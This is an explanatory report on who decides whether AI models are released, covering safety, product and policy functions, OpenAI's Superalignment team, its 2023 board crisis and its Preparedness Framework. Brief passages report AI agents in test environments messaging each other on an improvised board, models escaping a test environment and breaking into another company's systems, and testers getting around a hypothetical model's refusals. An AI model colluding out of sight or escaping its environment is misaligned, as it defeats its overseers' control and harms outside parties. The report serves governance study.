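# Who decides whether an AI model is safe to release: research, product and policy functions inside AI companies

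## How a release decision moves through an AI company

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models and release them as chatbots, programming tools and components of other firms' software. Before each release, researchers build the model, a product team waits to ship it, lawyers and policy staff give their views, and an executive or a committee decides whether it is safe enough. The staff who test the model for harm usually cannot make that decision themselves. How a company organizes these groups affects whether the people who can stop a release learn about a model's problems, and whether they act.

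By December 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These frameworks describe which dangerous capabilities a company tests for, which safeguards it applies if it finds them, and who decides. The last part is often the vaguest. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, found that even the fuller frameworks of leading developers sometimes do not make clear who has the authority to decide.

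### Who does what

Job titles differ from company to company, but the division of labour is broadly similar.

| Function | What it produces | What usually counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Trained models and new methods | More capable models, ahead of rivals |
| Product | Features, applications and the launch schedule | Users, revenue and launches on time |
| Safety | Tests for harm, safeguards and risk assessments | Harms that never happen |
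| Product policy | Rules for what a product may do and what users may do with it | Rules that staff can enforce, and few scandals |
| Public policy | Positions on legislation and relations with governments | Laws the company can live with |
| Legal | Advice on liability and regulation | Few lawsuits and penalties |
| Board | Oversight of the executives | The company's long-term value and, at some companies, a public mission |

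The safety function means everyone who tests models for harm or designs safeguards, in any part of the company. Its measure of success in the table is hard to apply because nobody can easily count harms that did not occur. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics*, and this was a recurring complaint. Product teams worked towards goals between two weeks and three months away. One interviewee said an argument about speculative harm did not compare with a promise to "contribute 20% to our main goal metric". Lawyers had an easier time, and another interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a regulatory requirement, that would override any amount of disagreement among executives.

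### From the end of training to launch

Suppose a company has just finished training a model called Heron, and its product team wants to add it to the company's chatbot in ten weeks.

Research passes a copy of the model to the safety function, whose testers try to draw out its most dangerous abilities. Heron scores slightly above the company's threshold on a test of how much it can help someone make a pathogen. This is a safety finding, which means any test result, incident or expert judgement that a model or feature may cause harm. Perhaps a dozen people know about it, and they can already disagree about what it means. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, scores fixed in advance inform the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound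 the tests were. This discretion can favour caution, as when OpenAI, by its own account, treated models as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out. Managers who want to protect a launch could use the same discretion to explain away a bad score.

Testers also need time, but they seldom set the schedule. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work and found that they often have to fit into timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams. As a result, some can manage only surface-level evaluations. One scientist interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues joined a high-priority product three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

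While testing continues, employees start using Heron for their own work. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release. This stage is useful because staff who use a model every day see things that tests miss. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused access to a model trained for long tasks after limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught.

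A warning sign at this stage is useful only if someone recognises it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 that AI agents in separate test environments were writing to each other on an improvised message board. The group says the team did not understand the significance of this. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

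Next the product team builds Heron into the chatbot, and product policy staff write rules for its use. At this stage, safety staff can lack the information and access they need to assess the product. Interviewees told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams had kept release dates secret, and that one product's ethics staff had no test access matching what customers would get, so they had to write scripts to scrape its output. Teams also negotiate over safety findings. In one case the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product, but the product team considered that function a selling point. The product team kept the function and accepted the more conservative recommendations for other parts of the system.

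In milder cases, the company postpones the full fix: safety and product staff agree to spread the work over several later releases, or the product team quickly blocks certain words without addressing the cause. Some interviewees who worked on generative AI said their companies had already known about problems that dominated the news after a launch and had chosen not to prioritise them.

With two weeks to go, Heron's file reaches a release review. The reviewers weigh the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards and that someone must accept or refuse. They will probably read a summary, and each manager who shortens it could change "above the threshold" to "near the threshold, with safeguards in place". Company rules determine who hears the original version, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces several such rules. At Amazon, the testers report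 any result over a critical threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president in charge of the team that developed the model. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, a working group chooses which issues to raise with the board, so the directors may never see an issue that the group sets aside. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief scientist has the final say on safety.

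If the reviewers approve Heron, the company launches it and publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. New findings then come in from users and monitoring, and somebody has to decide whether any of them justifies withdrawing the model.

### Four decision rights

A sentence like "the safety team was involved" conceals too much to be useful. Four separate powers are at work in Heron's release:

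1. to measure the risk, which requires access to the model, time and staff;
2. to recommend a course of action;
3. to decide whether the model goes out, and on what terms;
4. to reverse that decision, before or after launch.

A company can give the jobs of measuring risks, recommending a decision, making it and overseeing the process to different people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, executives approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Safety staff nearly always do the measuring and often make recommendations. Ahlawat and colleagues found that safety staff have less power after that. Their interviewees had far more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them, because measurement disrupts nobody's plans. Several thought this was proper, since they saw their role as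 supplying information and believed that product managers, who also had to consider usefulness and cost, should make the final decision.

The four rights let a company separate responsibility for the work from accountability for the outcome. Heron's testers are responsible for the quality of their tests, while whoever accepted the residual risk is accountable for what Heron does in the world. When a company doesn't name that person, blame tends to fall on staff with "safety" in their job titles, even if they recommended against the launch.

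Companies have been more willing to write down how they approve a launch than who owns the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' documents. Six companies earned 75% for their go/no-go protocols, while nine earned 25% or less for defining who owns the risk. Cohere names the person who makes the decision but earned only 10% for its go/no-go protocol, presumably because outsiders cannot tell what would make that person refuse a release.

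### Where the safety function sits

Safety staff commonly report in one of three ways. In the first, they report to the head of research. They see a model while it is still in training and can influence how their colleagues train it, but their manager's main task is to produce capable models. In the second, they report to a product or engineering head. They work close to features, users and launch dates, but their manager has promised those dates to someone else. In the third, they report directly to the chief executive or the board. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a version of this. Its frontier models are overseen by a four-member governance board made up of two executives from the responsible-AI side, the company's top lawyer and the manager in charge of technology risk.

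In practice, AI companies mix the research, product and policy functions. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the job was in the Safety Systems organisation and would involve working across research, policy and product teams. An organisation chart shows only the reporting line, the chain of managers who set a team's budget, priorities and promotions.

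That chain is the main argument for separation. A tester whose manager needs Heron to ship has a reason to describe the pathogen result mildly, and a manager who wants fewer such results can hire fewer testers. Banks have long used a similar principle, the three lines of defence, which separates the people who run a business from those who oversee its risks and those who audit both. There is plenty of evidence of commercial pressure on safety work in AI companies. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues mention that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development, and many describe pushback from leaders when such work would cost money or delay a launch. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) identified weak and unaccountable decision-making as a major obstacle.

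Pressure can also work without anyone giving an order. Some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed narrowed their requests in advance because they expected the product team to refuse. Nobody overruled them, so there is no record of a disagreement.

The usual objection to separation is that independent staff know less and have less influence. "We had no actual responsibility for any product," said one member of a central ethics team, which had its own engineers and designers but had to look for products to work on. Such teams relied on personal relationships to learn what was planned, and often ended up working with whichever product managers cared about ethics. They were also easy to cut, and several interviewees lost their jobs before or after their interviews. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) makes the objection more harshly, saying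 that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings that nobody acts on, since its members are not the people closest to the models. It also gives the counterargument that once a company divides the work among subject teams, no single team has a full view of the risks.

The evidence for launch pressure is much stronger than the evidence for any particular remedy. In 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed ethics staff but none of the product leaders they dealt with. The interviews largely concerned fairness, toxicity and misinformation, where mistakes are bad but seldom catastrophic. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included controlled experiments. Still, Ahlawat's interviewees said product teams responded to release reviews that leadership had made compulsory, executives who sided with the ethics team, public crises and lawyers' rulings.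 None of these follows automatically from where a team sits in the organization. A safety team within research that is guaranteed a hearing with whoever decides on the release may well do better than an independent team that has to ask for access.

### Did the finding change the release?

Four questions make cases from different companies comparable:

1. Was there a safety finding?
2. Did it reach the person or body with the right to decide?
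3. Did the release change, in its date, its safeguards, its audience or whether it happened at all?
4. Is there evidence that the finding was the reason?

The fourth question is the hardest to answer, because launches slip for many reasons, including software bugs and shortages of computing power. Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI board committee on safety. Not For Private Gain reports that he testified, in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that on other occasions its requests for more data had held a model up. So a body with real power intervened, and releases were delayed. Because the reasons for the two formal requests are not public, the first and last questions remain open.

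A "no" to the third question also does not prove that a company failed. The decision-maker may have read the full finding, judged the remaining risk to be small and accepted it. Others may dispute that judgement, but it is different from not knowing about the finding.

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from leaks, resignations and the companies themselves, and each source has its own bias. A leaked account may have the facts right but describe them wrongly. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW repeated the story without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's flat denial. Both sides agreed that the work was now divided by subject, with senior staff leading on biological and cyber risks, but they disagreed about whether this counted as disbanding the team.

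People who resign in protest have seen a dispute from the inside, but they have generally lost it, and colleagues who thought the finding was weak have little reason to publish their side. The timing of a departure proves little on its own, as TNW concedes about the order of events at OpenAI that summer. Companies also choose what to disclose. They write system cards for models they have already decided to release, so a model cancelled because of a finding will rarely appear in one. The public record therefore probably overrepresents failures, because people leak them and have little reason to mention successes.

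Better evidence may soon be available. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models from inside the company, under protocols that cover discussions with employees and the handling of disputes. These assessors could help establish that a finding existed, but showing what executives did with the finding would require access to the decision itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists release gates, escalation and override controls among the things a company's own auditors could examine.

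## OpenAI, 2023 to 2024: separate safety teams without power over releases

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a safety team called Superalignment, which it disbanded ten months later. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The team had well-known leaders, its own research agenda and a public promise of resources, which is much of what people ask for when they argue that safety staff should be separate from product work.

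### A pledge of computing power

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever argued that existing alignment methods relied on people supervising AI systems, and that people would not be able to supervise a system much smarter than themselves. Their team gave itself four years to carry out its plan, which was to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and run it at great scale on the alignment problem. To do this, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, automate the search for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

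All of this uses a lot of compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI therefore promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years. Because that amount was fixed in July 2023, its share of OpenAI's total compute would shrink as the company bought more chips. Spread evenly, it would have given the team 5% of the July 2023 stock each year, or 2.5% of the total once the company's holdings had doubled. OpenAI was also unclear about who would get the compute. At the top of the announcement it dedicated the 20% to the new team's effort, but further down it dedicated the same 20% to the problem of aligning superintelligence, on which it expected many teams to work.

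OpenAI gave the team no part in releases and described its work as additional to existing efforts on the safety of ChatGPT and other current models. This was defensible, since people who study systems that do not exist yet have no special insight into whether a new chatbot is ready to release. However, it left the team with little leverage inside the company except the quality of its research, and other managers allocated the chips that research required.

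### The board removes Sam Altman, then takes him back

Sutskever also had influence as a director. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business. In November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and chose Sutskever to tell him, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The staff rebelled, Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part, and Altman returned to his job within days. Sutskever and several others who had voted for the dismissal left the board.

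The episode is the best test from this period of the power to reverse a decision, although the directors were not trying to stop a particular model. A board that can dismiss the chief executive can in principle undo any release the chief executive approves, but it must know about the release and be able to make the dismissal last, and OpenAI's board had trouble with both.

At the time, the directors explained only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Witnesses gave more details under oath in 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk went to trial. Musk, a co-founder who now runs the rival developer xAI, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the nonprofit's mission.

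Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board "voiced extreme concern" that the company had released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her account alone would be weak evidence, but it is consistent with Toner's.

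OpenAI's directors did not know about the launch of ChatGPT in advance, so they could not have weighed any safety findings before it. No one has disclosed a finding that should have stopped the launch. In the executives' defense, boards do not normally approve individual products, and OpenAI at first presented ChatGPT as a research preview. Even so, in late 2022 the board had no practical power over releases, whatever its legal authority.

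Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

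In a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors before Altman's dismissal, Sutskever described a dispute about GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board, a review body that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. In a deposition in October 2025, he said that he had heard about the dispute from Murati and had not checked her account with the company lawyer it concerned. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review.

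There is sworn evidence that a chief executive misdescribed a safeguard to a senior colleague, but none that the model escaped review or that a review would have found a problem. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side paid to testify, argued that if Molo's facts were right, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. This seems correct, because nobody knows in advance which models a review will find problems with.

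Altman rejected the witnesses' portrayal of him. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge adopted its verdict, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict resolved Musk's claims about the nonprofit's mission, not whether Altman kept his directors informed.

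The directors gave reasons for dismissing Altman that went beyond any one release. Toner told the court there was "no single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Fellow director Tasha McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman.

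OpenAI announced in March 2024 that an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale had similarly attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The crisis still had a bearing on safety, because a board that cannot trust its chief executive's reports about the business also cannot rely on what it hears about risk.

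Altman's dismissal did not last because the directors had the legal power to dismiss him but needed the staff to keep working for his replacement. McCauley testified that she and others heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". Sutskever said that executives told the board the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that he signed a letter supporting Altman's return to prevent that.

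Parts of the case against Altman were also weak. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people it named. He later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. The staff revolt may therefore have been a reasonable check on a small group that acted on weak evidence. But the board's strongest power still worked only if employees, many of whom owned shares in the company, agreed to its use.

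The directors' own seats were not secure. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to inappropriate for a director. He and Altman discussed whether to ask her to leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea. After Altman returned, Toner and McCauley were no longer on the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

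### How Superalignment ended

Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI after Altman's return, though he did not formally leave until May 2024. According to Kahn's sources, the Superalignment team had now lost the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for its share of the chips.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could apply for extra "flex" compute between budgets. The team's regular allocation was far below the pledge, and managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those who took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI commented for the article.

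One source said nobody had told the team how to count the 20% it had been pledged. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last reading, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its promise until the summer of 2027, three years after it disbanded the team. A more exact promise would at least have given Leike something to hold his managers to.

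Five of the sources thought the shortage grew worse after the November crisis, while another said it had troubled the team from the start. If the five are right, the team's compute depended heavily on the position of one man, the co-founder and director who led it. If the other is right, the team was short of chips even while he led it, which is arguably worse. The sources are not very independent of one another, and all were close enough to the team's work to think it deserved more. Every research team at an AI company wants more chips and is refused fairly often, but OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its compute only to this one.

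The team did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Kahn's source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned in May 2024, the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He ended by urging OpenAI's employees to change the company's culture themselves (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other research.

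Altman and Brockman replied the next day, thanking Leike and agreeing that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, with much more weight on models under development than on theories about future ones. They did not address the compute shortage. *Major controversy erupts at OpenAI* (2024), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, criticized the reply for giving few specifics about how OpenAI put safety first in developing its current models.

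Apart from the argument about chips, there is a disagreement about whether researchers can learn how to control future systems by testing current ones. If they can, it makes sense to spread alignment researchers among the people who build models, and a separate team is useful but not essential. Superalignment's founders thought that human supervision, the central method, would stop working once systems became much smarter than people. In that case, testing and improving current models could seem to work until quite late. Events up to May 2024 could not settle the question.

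Leike complained about priorities and resources. He did not name a model that OpenAI had released despite a bad test result, so the answer to the first question of the four-question test is no, and the other three do not apply. His team's warnings about compute reached people who could act on them, but those people turned the team down. This is evidence that OpenAI underfunded research it had called vital, but not that it released an unsafe product in 2024.

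The shortage still affects release decisions, though more slowly. Measuring a risk requires equipment as well as permission, and a company that neglects research on supervising advanced models will have weaker tests when it has one to release.

### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

Kahn's sources asked him not to name them because some feared for their jobs and some feared losing their vested equity, the shares in OpenAI that they had already earned. OpenAI's exit agreements contained a non-disparagement clause that let the company take back a former employee's vested equity if that person criticised it in public or even admitted that the clause existed. Employees had also heard that anyone who refused to sign would forfeit their equity.

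The news site Vox reported these terms in May 2024, as the Superalignment team was breaking up. Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that it was already changing its exit paperwork, and that former employees who were worried could come to him. Later that month OpenAI told former staff it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the non-disparagement terms except where the obligation was mutual.

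Even if OpenAI never used the clause, people had to decide what to say knowing that it might. A former employee's silence before the withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that the person was content, because someone with serious worries could have signed the same document and kept just as quiet as someone with none. The people who did speak either felt strongly enough to risk a great deal of money or had a reporter's promise of anonymity. Their accounts may well be true, but they don't show how many of their colleagues agreed.

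The withdrawal removed one reason for former employees to stay silent, but others remained. Many still own shares, which lose value if the company's reputation suffers. Sutskever testified in 2026 that his were worth about $7 billion, Republic World reported.

The number of departures is not much help either, because people leave for different reasons. By August 2024, at least eight more people had left after Sutskever and Leike, including co-founder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024). A cluster like this suggests that something was wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April, told Vox that he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very advanced AI responsibly. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had a big new idea that seemed to suit a new company better, although many people took his exit as a judgment on safety at OpenAI.

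### AGI Readiness and the limits of advice

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, after the withdrawal, and explained his reasons in unusual detail. He had worked there for more than six years, first as a researcher on its policy team, then as head of policy research and finally as senior adviser for AGI readiness. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of work.) His group studied what advanced AI might do to society and what companies and governments should do about it. It was separate from both product policy and public policy. Campbell, a member of the team, testified that it was particularly worried about a few companies gaining control of too much AI capability.

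The team had some effect on releases. Brundage, in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, credits the groups he led with starting OpenAI's programme of testing by outside experts and driving its first several system cards. In his last role, he advised the executives and the board on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were ready to manage increasingly powerful AI. He concluded that neither was. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that whether OpenAI and the world are on course to be ready when it matters is a separate question.

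One of his main reasons for leaving was to publish more freely. Whatever OpenAI released now drew so much scrutiny, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules, but the constraints had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to be suspicious of policy ideas from a company with money at stake. He had already told OpenAI's executives and board a fair amount about what he thought they needed to fix, and expected to do more good from outside.

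OpenAI broke up the team as Brundage left. Its economists went to the company's new chief economist, the other members joined various teams, and some projects passed to a new group called Mission Alignment. Campbell could look for another post at OpenAI but saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left too. She testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products while she was there, and that its mission would be hard to achieve without the kind of work she wanted to do. Brundage, however, still recommended OpenAI as a place to work and called recent additions to the board a step in the right direction.

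Brundage's advice is harder to assess than Leike's complaint because it was confidential. He says it reached both the executives and the board, which would answer the second of the four questions. He did not publish the gaps he identified, so outsiders cannot tell whether any concerned a particular model or whether OpenAI changed a release in response.

### Research, advice and resignation

The table sets the two teams beside the board they worked under, using the four decision rights.

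| | Superalignment | AGI Readiness | Nonprofit board in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the risk | Yes, for future systems, with chips that other managers allotted | In part, by helping to start outside testing | Only through what executives and staff told it |
| Recommend | On research | On the company's readiness, to executives and the board | Yes, when it knew a decision was coming |
| Decide on a release | No | No | In law, but it did not know about ChatGPT's launch |
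| Reverse a release | No | No | Indirectly, by dismissing the chief executive |

Neither team could hold up a launch, control its own budget or prevent its own abolition. Lack of control over the budget may have been a more serious weakness than lack of a veto. A team with no veto can still produce research that is hard to ignore, but only if it has the means to do the research. At OpenAI, the executives who rationed Superalignment's chips also had to supply other research and products. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that OpenAI needed huge amounts of computing power to develop commercial products, but said that its mission did not necessarily require it.

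Members of both teams could also resign, and for a few days in May 2024 the resignations got more attention than the teams' research had. But each person could do this only once, and OpenAI lost the people best placed to notice the next problem. Within two weeks of Leike's posts, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee to oversee safety decisions. The timing suggests that his resignation may have been the reason, but does not prove it.

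## OpenAI's written rules on who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, includes a one-page appendix (Appendix B) on who decides whether to release a potentially catastrophic model. A group of senior staff advises, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The procedure covers only risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework tracks three kinds of capability that could cause harm on that scale: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and improving AI itself.

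### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by giving a novice real help with a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented danger, for example by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

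The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, advises on releases. Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the SAG a Capabilities Report. The SAG then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. If the model is over a threshold, the SAG also gets a Safeguards Report, which includes an estimate of the remaining risk. The SAG can find the safeguards sufficient and recommend release, ask for more tests of them, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger safeguards or a narrower release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

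The SAG itself approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether a doubtful case falls under the framework. It sends its other conclusions to "OpenAI Leadership" as advice. Appendix B defines OpenAI Leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who accepts any residual risk and makes the go or no-go decision.

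Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, a post OpenAI expects to rotate. The chair makes final decisions for the group as needed, so a single leadership appointee can settle a disagreement among the advisers.

Leadership can also decide without the SAG. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by dragging it out. OpenAI did not limit this clause to emergencies, for which it has a separate fast track, or to cautious decisions. As written, the clause would let leadership shut down a dangerous model without waiting for a meeting, which is sensible in an emergency. It would also let the chief executive approve a launch before the SAG had finished its review.

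### From fixed ceilings to judgement

OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023, a few weeks after Sam Altman's return. The chain of command was much the same. The chief executive appointed the SAG's members for a year at a time, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The board could overrule Altman and the other executives, as Maginative's *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks* noted. OpenAI (2023) expected the Superalignment team, among others, to help recommend safeguards, but the company disbanded that team five months later.

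The bigger change was in what these people had to decide. The 2023 version rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if every risk was medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if none was above high. A chief executive who wanted to release a model still rated high would have had to get the rating changed, change the rule or break it. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower levels and replaced the maximum allowed rating with a judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The chief executive can now disagree with the SAG's judgement without breaking the rules.

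OpenAI had a technical reason for the change. Under the 2023 method, staff repeated the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach the company later called flawed. Such tests can miss protections outside the model. For example, if OpenAI let only vetted laboratories use a model, the model's score would stay the same even though the risk had fallen. The new standard can account for such protections, so it is probably more accurate, but it is also easier to interpret loosely.

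The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the revisions, though several praised OpenAI for publishing an update voluntarily.

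In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework again. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company by then thought the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. The immediate problem was Astra, an unreleased model that seemed to be reaching the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point, according to Fortune (2026), and the company paused some training for two weeks.

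OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It seems not to have done so. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September 2026 and released it two days later under the existing framework. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It appears not to have published an updated framework by early December.

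So nobody outside the company can say whether the rewrite will change who decides. The August announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was mostly about monitoring, alignment and security during training, and did not mention the SAG or the board's safety committee.

Under a new OpenAI rule, automated monitoring alerts the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that a model must now pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely. Both rules stop work by default when there is doubt, whereas in the release procedure the SAG's doubts stop a launch only if the chief executive or the board agrees.

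### If the advisers say no

Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model from the start of this report, belongs to OpenAI. The SAG has found that it exceeds the High threshold for biology. Testers have discovered a way around its refusals, and the monitoring system takes two days to catch people who use that method. The SAG finds the safeguards insufficient and recommends six more weeks of work, with access only for vetted customers in the meantime. The chief executive wants to launch to everyone in two weeks.

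| Party | Moves open to it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SAG | Ask for more tests or an outside expert's opinion; recommend a delay, stronger safeguards or a narrower release | Cannot block the launch |
| Chief executive | Accept the advice, seek a compromise, name someone else to decide, or overrule the SAG | The board can reverse the decision |
| Other employees | Ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation; report a suspected violation | OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive details |
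| Board and its safety committee | Demand reports, reverse the decision, order a different course | Must know there is something to review |
| Regulators in California and the EU | Act if OpenAI has broken the law | Depend largely on what OpenAI reports |

OpenAI also promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, so the chief executive could not say that the SAG was right and launch Heron anyway without contradicting that promise. To launch it, the chief executive would have to conclude that two days is fast enough, or that few people will find the way around the refusals. Appendix B leaves that conclusion to the chief executive, even though the SAG has studied the evidence more closely.

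Leadership could also change the rules. The SAG reviews proposed amendments to the framework and makes a recommendation, but leadership has the final decision on those too. If a rival had already released a similar model with weaker protection, the chief executive could try to use the clause about rivals, which would at least require a public announcement.

The SAG has fewer options once the chief executive has refused. Appendix B does not require anyone to tell the board that leadership has rejected a recommendation, and it gives the SAG no separate way to do so. A member could presumably contact a director, but would be bypassing the person who decides on reappointments. Members could also use the company's procedure for raising concerns. That procedure would help them most if the chief executive had broken the framework, but overruling the SAG doesn't break it.

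If Heron launches, the public will get a system card. For major releases, OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked area, its reasons for the release and, for a High model, information about the safeguards. It can redact or summarise any of this. It has not committed to publishing the SAG's recommendation, so the six-week proposal would probably become public only through a leak. If the chief executive accepts the delay, the public may learn nothing, because these commitments apply to models that OpenAI releases.

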